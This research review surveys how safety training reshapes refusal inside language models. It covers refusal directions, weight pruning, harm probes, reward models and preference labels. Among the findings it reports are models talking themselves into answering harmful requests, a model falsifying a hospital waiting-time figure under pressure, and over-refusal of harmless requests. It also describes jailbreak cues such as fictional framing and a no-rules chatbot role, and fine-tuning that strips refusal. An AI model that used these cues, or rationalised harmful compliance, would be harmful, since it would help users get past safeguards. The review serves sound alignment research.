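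$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \frac{P_h(\mathcal{R})}{P_h(\mathcal{C})}$$

The *Refusal Writing Score* of a module is the change in this quantity when the module adds its update:

$$\text{RWS} = \text{RES}(h_{\text{after}}) - \text{RES}(h_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose an MLP layer raises RES from −3 to −1 on a harmful prompt, so that refusal words go from 0.05 to 0.37 times as likely as compliance words. The layer scores 2, the size of the increase. If it raises RES from −3 to −2.5 on a harmless prompt, it scores 0.5. The difference, 1.5, is its *harm-selective* writing. A module that pushed every prompt equally towards refusal would have zero harm-selective writing.

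| Harm-selective refusal writing | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the net amount rose after post-training | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Negative writing per unit of positive writing | 0.78 → 0.32 | 1.66 → 1.20 |
| Positive writing relative to unrelated word lists | 1.10 → 4.20 | 0.77 → 1.63 |
| Median share of positive writing in the last quarter of layers | 23% → 64% | – |

The third row rules out the possibility that training just makes MLP layers affect all words more strongly. Weng and colleagues also intervened on early attention, which shifted the final refusal score. Restoring the later MLP updates to their original values removed much of that shift, and more than restoring the later attention updates did. This supports a pathway in which attention detects harm and MLP layers turn that signal into a refusal.

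The main comparison measured base models at the last token of the prompt, but instruction-tuned models at the point in the chat template where the answer begins. When Weng and colleagues used the same inputs and positions for both models in six pairs, MLP writing still increased in all six, but its distribution across layers varied. The evidence that MLP writing increases is therefore stronger than the evidence that the increase is concentrated in late layers.

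The score also depends on when it is measured. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, refusal writing stayed weak throughout the reasoning and rose sharply when the answer began. Because the score tracks the choice of opening words, it could miss a model that declines by giving a safe alternative, as GPT-5's training encourages.

### Fine-tuning and preference training compared

None of this separates the effects of SFT from those of preference training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) included an SFT model alongside the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to fit a refusal direction in each model, then tested all three directions in the Instruct model.

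| Direction used in the Instruct model | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |
| From the SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| From the Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction barely affected refusal, while the SFT model's direction controlled a good deal of it. This suggests that SFT can establish much of the refusal direction before any preference training. However, different developers trained the SFT and Instruct models from the same base, so the gap between 36% and 1% can't be attributed to preference training.

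The base direction still gives some control over the SFT model. Adding it raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. A direction for truthfulness, by contrast, transferred almost perfectly. Base-model probes classified statements in the later models about as accurately as those models' own probes did.

Llorente-Saguer found that harm directions from base models could still detect harmful prompts in instruction-tuned models in three families out of four. Du and colleagues also derived their base direction from harmful and harmless prompts. If Llorente-Saguer's result and theirs both hold for the same model, the base direction still carries information about harm after training, but refusal depends mostly on a new direction. Nobody has yet shown this with a single protocol, and Llorente-Saguer's models were much smaller.

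DPO can weaken refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models before and after DPO on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers. Refusals on harmful-request benchmarks fell by 9.1 percentage points on average, and by 6.8 points in models that had seen safety data at the end of pretraining. Those models had gone through the same SFT, so the internal effects of DPO depend on both its preference data and what the model learned in pretraining.

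### One main direction and several smaller ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared SFT and DPO more directly. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refuses plainly harmful requests, and trained it further to refuse *jailbreaks*, which disguise a harmful request or otherwise get round safety training. This training cut the average harmfulness score from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they fitted the best linear map from the activations before training to those after it:

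$$h_{\text{after}} \approx W h_{\text{before}} + b$$

The vector $b$ is a shift that every prompt receives, and the matrix $W - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, captures changes that depend on the prompt. Pan and colleagues decomposed this matrix into perpendicular directions and counted how many mattered using effective rank, which Shah and colleagues also applied to harm probes.

Suppose the matrix has singular values 10, 3 and 1. Their squares are 100, 9 and 1, which sum to 110. The first direction accounts for 100/110, or 91%, of the total, and the first two account for 99%. The effective rank is therefore 1 at a threshold of 90% and 2 at a threshold of 95%, so whether a change looks one-dimensional can depend on the threshold.

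The effective rank was low throughout compared with the roughly 4,000 possible dimensions. With SFT it was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20, and returned to 1 at the final layer. With DPO it kept rising up to the final layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on pairs leads to more varied outputs. The two methods also used different training examples, so the loss may not be the only cause of the difference.

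In later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and several smaller directions responded to features of the jailbreaks. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", another to the name "ChatGPT" in a prompt that asked the model to play a chatbot without rules, and a third to the instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, I'm happy to help". These interpretations rest partly on a handcrafted prompt, but Pan and colleagues also found that removing such trigger words from harmful prompts made the trained model refuse less often.

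The request was just as harmful without the trigger words, so the mismatch suggests that the model had learned to refuse partly because of the disguise. A preference pair that favours refusing a disguised request rewards the refusal whether the model refuses because of the harm or because of the disguise.

The method detects only changes, so an existing representation of harm that training left unchanged would not appear in $W - I$.

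### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

So far, the evidence fits the view that safety training changes only the surface, adding a refusal mechanism to an otherwise unchanged model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, complicated this view by looking at individual weights. They jailbroke each model, collected its harmful answers, and gave every weight $w$ a score:

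$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes $\mathcal{L}$ by roughly $-I(w)$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score $I(w)$ of −0.1, so removing it raises $\mathcal{L}$ by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues set the weights with the most negative average scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

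Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Scores on general benchmarks mostly fell little, and instruction following fell the most. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions, including some about personal finance.

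Extra refusals don't explain the whole drop in harmful output. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and also wrote the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue, pruning still reduced harmful output. The pruned models often produced incoherent text instead.

The same weights contributed to different kinds of harmful answers. Pruning weights identified from answers about malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded prompts that fitted both the training and test categories. The weights for answering trivia questions hardly overlapped with the ones for harmful answers. The harmful answers might share weights because they are all harmful, or because they all respond to requests the model has learned to refuse. The spillover to financial questions makes the second explanation plausible.

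To test whether training produces this arrangement, Orgad and colleagues pruned base and aligned models by varying amounts. For the same reduction in harmful output, aligned models lost less trivia accuracy than base models, so the weights they used to generate harmful content were more compact and separable. The researchers call this *mechanistic compression*. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, didn't show it once they disabled refusal.

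In the OLMo 3 checkpoints after pretraining and after SFT, most of the apparent separation depended on refusal and vanished when the researchers disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, some of the separation remained even with refusal disabled. Maruyama and Pace had found that the harm directions for requests barely moved between these stages in OLMo 3. Together, the two studies suggest that DPO largely preserved how the model recognises harmful requests but reorganised how it produces harmful answers. However, this evidence comes from one series of checkpoints, and the DPO model has also had more training than the SFT model.

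Preference training can therefore change more than refusal without removing the ability to produce harmful answers. The unpruned aligned models still gave harmful answers when jailbroken, so compression alone doesn't make a model safer. The pruned models kept the underlying knowledge. They could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored harmful answers.

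### Behaviour and belief

Raina and colleagues, who see DPO as a form of steering, make a stronger version of the surface claim. They argue that DPO teaches a model to act as if it held certain values without changing what it believes, and that this happens mainly in the last few layers.

In one study, researchers trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with DPO on general assistant data. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the base model's final-layer activation from the DPO model's, then averaged these shifts into one vector. Most individual shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average. Subtracting the average from the DPO model's activations almost restored the base model's behaviour.

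The second result follows closely from the first, because if every shift is nearly the same, subtracting the average shift nearly restores the original final-layer activation and the original output. The second result is weak evidence about what changed in earlier layers. The shared shift may also have little to do with values, since a base model trained directly on assistant conversations must learn to write like an assistant. A cosine of 0.94 still leaves a perpendicular component about a third as long as the shift, which could contain much of the prompt-dependent change.

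Pan and colleagues found that DPO's effective rank rises towards the output. This need not contradict Raina and colleagues' finding, because the two studies measured different things. For example, if training added one fixed vector to every activation, the stacked shifts that Raina and colleagues analysed would have rank 1, whereas in Pan and colleagues' method $b$ would absorb the vector and $W - I$ would be zero.

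A fixed shift in the log-odds of refusing could produce selective refusal. Suppose the log-odds are −4 for a harmful request and −8 for a harmless one, so the base model answers both. Adding 6 to each gives 2 and −2, and the model now refuses only the harmful request. The selectivity comes entirely from the base model, since the gap between the two requests is still 4. But Weng and colleagues found that MLP layers widened this gap in all 18 pairs, which a fixed shift at the end of the network would not do. Their comparison doesn't show whether SFT or preference training was responsible.

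If DPO were only steering, then steering with the same data should work as well. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared the two and found that steering generally does worse when there is plenty of training data, though one steering method was competitive with small amounts of good data. DPO gave the best resistance to both jailbreaks tested. Yang and colleagues had matched or beaten DPO by changing activations by 1% in 55% of neurons, which slightly reduced language quality. But they targeted toxic wording, which is probably easier to capture with one direction than resistance to jailbreaks is.

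Raina and colleagues never measured belief. The closest thing to it in these experiments is the model's representation of harm, and here the evidence mostly supports their view, because DPO hardly changed the harm directions in OLMo 3. This isn't necessarily a failure of DPO. If a base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, safety training mainly has to connect that distinction to behaviour, as Young's latent value hypothesis predicts.

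A more practical worry is whether the connection lasts. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, further fine-tuning on harmless data raised the success rate of jailbreaks against the DPO model by an average of 27 percentage points, the largest increase of any method. The DPO model's wrongful refusals fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, close to the 16.9% of a model that had the same fine-tuning but no added safety training. It still resisted both jailbreaks tested better than the steered models did.

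## Recognising harm and refusing are separate

If safety training mostly connects an existing harm signal to refusal, that connection could fail while the signal stays intact. Testing this requires measuring recognition of harm separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues did so by reading the model's activations at two places in the prompt.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. The whole request is available at both positions, but most earlier studies had used only the end of the template.

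Removing the closing template tokens reduced refusals of harmful AdvBench requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3. Part of the refusal decision may therefore form only at those tokens. However, removing them also departs from the format the models were trained on, which could itself weaken refusal.

The clustering test compares what each position encodes. At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

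$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score groups a request with the harmful requests that the model refused. The requests the model handled wrongly are the informative ones, because harm and refusal differ only when it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

| Request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the template |
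|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, all three models on average grouped requests mainly by harm, while at the end of the template they grouped them mainly by refusal. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, and only the end of the instruction showed grouping by harm in every model.

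Wording could explain part of the result measured at the end of the instruction. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and the pool of accepted ones also included XSTest prompts, so the two groups had a similar style. But wording doesn't easily explain why the grouping reverses a few tokens later.

### Opposite effects from steering

Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was about 0.1. A low cosine alone is weak evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate, because Llorente-Saguer found a large angle between two directions that both detected harm.

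Ordinary steering didn't separate the harm and refusal directions either. At the best layer in Llama 3, adding the harm direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harm direction might cause refusal by making requests seem harmful, or both directions might push the model directly towards refusal.

The *reply-inversion task* distinguishes these explanations. After the request, the prompt asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Perceiving harm now calls for an agreeable answer instead of a refusal. The argument then runs as follows:

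1. The prompt stays the same with and without steering, so the added vector must cause any change in the answer.
2. If both directions pushed on a single quantity, they should move the answer the same way, as they do with ordinary requests.
3. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed Qwen2's answers from "No" to "Certainly". Subtracting it from harmful requests changed them from "Certainly" to "No".
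4. Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No", while subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". Subtracting it from harmful requests did not make the model call them harmless.
5. The two directions therefore have different effects. The harm direction changes the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly changes whether the reply sounds like a refusal.

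Results were similar in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question. But the comparison has a weakness. The researchers added the harm direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction throughout the prompt because it had almost no effect otherwise. The opposite results could therefore depend partly on where each direction was added.

In another experiment, the researchers took directions from several token positions but added each one in the same place, only before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama 3, which is good evidence that it carries the model's judgment of harm. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change this judgment is weaker, because a strong push towards "No" could hide a rise in perceived harm. Zhao and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and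 don't claim that models always represent harm and refusal separately.

Harm directions also varied more between kinds of harm than refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, while the equivalent figure for refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting this harm direction made the model call all the test requests in the category harmless. Subtracting the harm direction for political campaigning had this effect on only 32% of the same requests, and subtracting the average harm direction across all categories had it on 52%. A single refusal mechanism may therefore have to respond to several fairly distinct harm signals.

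### What survives training towards compliance

If models represent harm and refusal separately, training could remove refusal without removing recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harm scores for those requests barely changed. Even at the end of the template, adding the difference between the representations of harmful and harmless requests to those of harmless requests still made the models refuse, though the effect weakened slightly with more training.

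The models generated the training answers themselves, so fine-tuning had little to change except their willingness to give them. More extensive training, or training on unfamiliar answers, could do more damage to their recognition of harm.

Zhao and colleagues used the surviving signal to build a filter called *Latent Guard*. It averages the harm score at the end of the instruction over all layers and flags a request if the result is positive. The two reference averages came from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and the filter needs no second model. The table compares it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of Latent Guard, then of Llama Guard 3.

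| Requests the chat model handled wrongly | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, undisguised, accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmful, accepted after persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, accepted inside a jailbreak template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, accepted with an adversarial suffix | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
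| Harmless, refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

The table includes only requests that the chat model handled wrongly, so Latent Guard's accuracy is also the share of these failures in which the harm signal was right. In Llama 2, the signal was right for 94% of the undisguised harmful requests that the model accepted, so in nearly all of these failures the model recognised the harm but didn't refuse. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the signal was right for only 59% and 55% of such requests. A better connection between the signal and refusal wouldn't have fixed the remaining failures, more than 40% in each model, because the signal was wrong too. Persuasion in particular often lowered the harm signal.

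Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar text. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of harmful text, depending on the category, while Llama Guard caught 50% to 94%. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the relevant category (50, for instance) raised the Qwen2 version's range to 83–95%. The extra examples may also have increased false alarms, which these figures don't measure because they cover only harmful text. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Llama 2 version caught 73% of the unsafe messages but passed only 35% of the safe ones. Latent Guard may have learned phrasing instead of harm, a criticism Wang and colleagues made of harm probes.

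### Calling a request harmful, then answering it

A simpler way to check whether a model recognises harm is to ask it. Yong and Bach (2025) did this in *Self-Jailbreaking* with nine open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All nine were *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Developers had made them by training existing models on reasoning tasks unrelated to safety, such as mathematics or code.

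The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark. After reasoning training, the rate rose to between 60% and 95%. But when Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether each of the same prompts was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time.

The chains of thought often contained excuses for answering. For example, a model reasoned that a request for a way to steal customers' card details might come from a security professional, though the prompt didn't mention one. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*, and found it in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Typical phrases from these excuses, such as "maybe the user", didn't appear in the published training data of s1.1, one of the models.

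Two of these findings are weaker than they look. All the prompts in the classification test were harmful, so a model that labelled every prompt unsafe would have scored 100%. Yong and Bach also report that the models correctly described the request as harmful in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases. But they found these cases by prompting a model to look for reasoning that recognised the harm and then explained it away, so the high figure follows partly from how they defined self-jailbreaking.

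They also measured the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model's internal activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. The directions had a cosine of about 0.1, much like the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2. Across 102 hand-checked cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite that sentence without the excuse, the compliance score changed by only −0.2 and the perceived-harm score by 0.1. Adding the perceived-harm direction after the excuse made the model refuse more often.

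So the model could recognise the harm when asked about it in a fresh prompt, but its own reasoning had weakened the harm signal by the time it answered. The mismatch in these cases is therefore not simply a failure to refuse despite a steady harm signal.

Adding 50 safety examples to the model's 1,000 reasoning examples cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, the rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained excuses in their reasoning, but the model complied less overall. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from making the model less compliant rather than from preventing the excuses.

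### How the type of training matters

Other kinds of training can damage a model's ability to recognise harm. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of making Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests: supervised training on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewards compliance, and editing the weights to remove the refusal direction. All three brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score of 5.

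The researchers then asked the altered models to rate how far harmful requests violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them, and how likely an answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The models trained by reinforcement learning gave ratings close to the originals, while the supervised models' ratings collapsed. Editing the weights left Llama's ratings almost unchanged but lowered Qwen's somewhat.

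Kabir and Tiganj tested whether the surviving judgment could still affect behaviour by adding an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering.

| Training | Model | Harmfulness without reflection | Harmfulness with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Llama | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Supervised training | Qwen | 4.8 | 4.1 |
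| Supervised training | Llama | 4.9 | 2.5 |

In Qwen, the contrast is large and fits the ratings. In Llama, the supervised model improved slightly more than the one trained by reinforcement learning, although the paper describes the effect on supervised models as negligible. A model's explicit ratings therefore don't reliably predict whether reflection will restore safe behaviour.

The supervised Llama model lost most of its mathematical ability as well as its judgment of harm. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 77.5%. Supervised training used a much higher learning rate, which means larger changes to the weights at each step. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the difference may come from the training settings rather than the type of training, and they didn't repeat the training runs.

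Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models to go along with almost any request. When asked about things that don't exist, the Llama model invented information 97% of the time, up from 16% before this training. Further training to admit when it couldn't answer cut this to 2%, but barely reduced how often it complied with harmful requests. A model can therefore relearn to decline impossible requests without relearning to decline harmful ones.

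### Acting against a moral judgment

Refusal is only one way a model can act on its judgment. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether models choose the actions they judge to be right. The main panel had 248 short scenarios, each with some pressure to break a moral norm. In one, a hospital employee must report an average waiting time of 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including the employee's own.

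The model receives each scenario in two separate prompts. In one, it plays the employee and picks an action from a fixed list, and in the other, it names the action the employee should choose. The *judgment–action gap* is the share of scenarios in which the model mostly picks the violating action but judges a different one to be right. In the hospital scenario, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged honest reporting to be right but entered a false figure in 20 of 32 runs.

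Among scenarios where the pressure influenced OLMo's choices to some degree, the gap was 19%. It was 10% in versions without the pressure and 58% when the system prompt instructed OLMo to commit the violation. The study selected these scenarios by the model's own actions, so the 19% doesn't estimate how often OLMo contradicts itself in general. The extra gap under pressure was barely distinguishable from zero on this measure, but clearer when the study compared the probabilities of the options.

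Before collecting data, Reblitz-Richardson specified a test of whether harm affects actions the same way it affects refusals. If it does, the gap should be smallest when the violating action harms an absent third party. The test subtracted the gap in those scenarios from the gap in scenarios about honesty, shortcuts and favouritism. The difference was −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.16, so it neither supports the prediction nor rules it out.

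The test was too small to settle the question. Only 18 scenarios in the harm group had a usable result, and the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.40 or more. The gap in the other groups averaged about 0.19, so the expected difference would have been less than half the detectable size even if the model had never acted against its judgment when a third party was at risk.

Evidence about post-training was clearer. On a wider set of 586 scenarios, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much the pressure raised the probability of the violating option when the model acted and when it judged. The increase was 0.028 larger for acting than for judging in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.001 larger in Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base weights. Post-training can therefore affect whether models with the same base develop a gap, although this gap is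 small. Tulu 3 already had no detectable gap after SFT, so the difference arose before preference training. The comparison doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

When OLMo and Llama were told to think about the stakes before choosing, their choices moved closer to their own judgments, whereas the reasoning that Yong and Bach studied had moved s1.1 towards harmful answers. In 264 further scenarios, following a written approval rule would let someone else come to harm. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect that person in 54% of cases when it answered immediately, but in only 25% after reasoning. A model may therefore follow a rule's wording even when this conflicts with preventing harm.

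### Refusing what the model represents as harmless

Models also refuse some requests that they represent as harmless. Llama 3 refused to answer "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?" and suggested a career counsellor. The harmless requests that Llama 2 refused had negative harm scores at the end of the instruction, meaning that the model represented them as harmless at that point. Latent Guard classified all of Llama 2's wrongly refused requests as harmless, along with 92% of Qwen2's and 79% of Llama 3's.

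Words such as "sever" or "strangle" may trigger these refusals without raising the harm signal. Making the harm signal more accurate would do little to prevent them, because the signal is already right. Weakening refusal everywhere would reduce them but also let more harmful requests through. A more targeted fix is to train the model to answer harmless requests that contain the trigger words. In the remaining 21% of Llama 3's wrongful refusals, the harm signal was wrong too, so the model would also need to learn that these requests are harmless.

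The right fix therefore depends on both whether the model internally represents a request as harmful and whether it refuses. The table below also counts it as refusing when the model withholds only the dangerous part of an answer, as GPT-5's training encourages.

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| High harm signal | No repair if the request is harmful. If it is harmless, correct the harm signal with similar harmless examples. | If the request is harmful, train the model to refuse when the signal is high, or use the signal as a filter. If it is harmless, correct the signal before relying on it. |
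| Low harm signal | If the request is harmless, train the model to answer requests with the same trigger words. If it is harmful, improve recognition, because the refusal doesn't depend on the harm. | No repair if the request is harmless. If it is harmful, teach the model to recognise that kind of harm before tying refusal to the signal. |

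## What a mismatch does to safety gains

Each link between a written principle and a model's behaviour can fail separately, and each failure should affect the safety gain differently.

| Link | What goes wrong | Expected effect on the safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| From principle to preference signal | The labels have little to do with harm, or favour the more harmful response | The gain shrinks or reverses on the kinds of request where the labels are wrong |
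| From preference signal to internal change | The labels are right, but the model learns some other cue that separates the pairs | The gain comes with side effects, such as refusing harmless requests |
| From harm recognition to behaviour | The model recognises harm, but refusal depends on something else | The gain looks sound on ordinary tests but disappears under disguised requests or further training |

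Researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour alone which link failed. A model that refuses more harmless requests may have learned a crude cue from good labels, or it may have accurately learned from over-cautious ones. To find out, researchers have to change one link and see how behaviour responds.

### Labels that rewarded compliance

The Allen Institute for AI accidentally reversed part of a safety gain when it trained OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. For each prompt, the institute collected responses from some of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them against a written rubric. The highest-graded response became the preferred one, and a random choice from the rest became the dispreferred one. The institute then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on 378,341 such pairs.

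Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that this DPO training taught the model to comply with harmful requests that end in a harmless formatting instruction. The web version of the study, published by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The SFT model always refused. The DPO model also refused the plain request, but it complied in 95% of samples when the prompt added "no more than 50 words". Across 120 real user prompts of this form, the DPO model gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, while the SFT model almost never did. The effect was larger in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

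To find the training pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used a difference of means:

1. Take a prompt that the SFT model refuses and the DPO model answers harmfully. Run both responses through the SFT model, and average the layer-20 activations over each response.
2. Subtract the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. Do this for 150 prompts and average the results to get the probe.
3. For each training pair, subtract the dispreferred response's average activation from the preferred one's.
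4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.
5. Remove the top-ranked pairs, or swap their labels, and repeat DPO from the SFT model.

In the highest-scoring pairs, with cosines near 0.6, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, while the reverse was true in the lowest-scoring pairs, with cosines near −0.6. The dataset therefore contained contradictory preferences for similar requests.

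Adding the probe to the SFT model's activations raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% when the prompt had a formatting instruction, but had little effect otherwise. So the probe captures harmful answering in response to formatting instructions, not harm in responses generally.

The study compared the probe's ranking with two others. One, adapted from a method called LESS, ranked pairs by how closely their effect on the model's weights resembled that of training on the harmful answers. The other used GPT-5-mini's ratings of how much more toxic the preferred response was than the dispreferred one. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after retraining. With the original data, the rate was 7.6%.

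| Ranking | Cost | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | $30 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Gradient similarity | $320 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Random | – | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs flagged by the probe cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the two more expensive methods reduced it more than the probe did.

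The 78% improvement calls for some caution. In the random row, swapping 30,000 labels also cut the behaviour by 35%, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right pairs. Removing 12,000 random pairs raised the rate to 8.2%, which suggests that retraining alone can move the rate by half a point or more. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

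Swapping also raised wrongful refusals on XSTest from 6.8% to 11.2% and lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 72.5% to 68.2%. Random swaps had almost the same effects (10.8% and 68.5%), so the likely cause is noisy labels rather than extra caution about harm. Filtering left maths accuracy unchanged.

Even with these caveats, the retraining experiments are good causal evidence that the labels produced the behaviour. The grader apparently tended to give less safe responses to these requests higher scores, which is a negative covariance in the gain formula. A grader that rewards following instructions could cause this, because a refusal doesn't follow any of them, including the word limit. The study didn't test that explanation, and adding instruction-following to the toxicity judge's criteria did not improve its ranking.

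The DPO model still refused the same requests when they came without a formatting instruction, so a standard safety test would have missed the reversal.

### A reward model that prefers harm

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, deliberately reversed the preference signal in two open reward models, which score responses as the preference model in Constitutional AI does. They trained the models further on 1,000 pairs of responses, with the harmful response labelled as better. All the pairs came from one domain, either medical or financial advice. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The response labelled as better says that an emergency visit is usually unnecessary, while the other says that a medical professional must see the child that day.

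The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains. Before the training, the reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B never preferred the harmful response. It preferred the harmful response 87.6% of the time after training on medical pairs, and 97.6% after training on financial pairs (another table in the paper gives 95.5%). The results for a reward model built on Qwen3-8B were similar.

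A reward model of this kind computes its score from the final-layer activation $h$ at the last token:

$$r = w^{\top}h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

where $w$ is a fixed readout vector and $\alpha$ is the angle between $w$ and $h$. An angle below 90° gives a positive score. Training shrank the angle between the activations for sound and harmful responses from 27.6° to 3.5°. It would be natural to conclude that the model had lost its ability to distinguish sound advice from harmful advice, and that this caused the reversal.

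A control experiment rules that out. Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was labelled as better. The angle shrank just as much, but this copy still mostly preferred sound advice.

| Llama reward model | Angle between sound and harmful | Sound to readout | Harmful to readout | Harmful response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
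| Original | 27.6° | 77.9° | 92.8° | 0% |
| Trained on politeness | 4.0° | 89.9° | 91.1° | 9.5% |
| Trained on medical harm | 3.5° | 90.0° | 89.0° | 87.6% |
| Trained on financial harm | 4.0° | 90.3° | 88.9° | 97.6% |

The angle between the vectors for sound and harmful responses measures how far apart they are, but not which scores higher. Swapping the two vectors would reverse the order of their scores and leave the angle unchanged. The response whose vector lies closer to the readout vector scores higher, and here the two differed by only about one degree in their angle to it.

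Puri and Prakash describe this small rotation as the mechanism of the reversal, but it locates the change without explaining why training on harmful medical advice also reversed preferences about careers and home repairs. Because the activations have nearly equal lengths and the readout vector barely moves, saying that harmful responses lie closer to the readout vector is almost the same as saying that they score higher.

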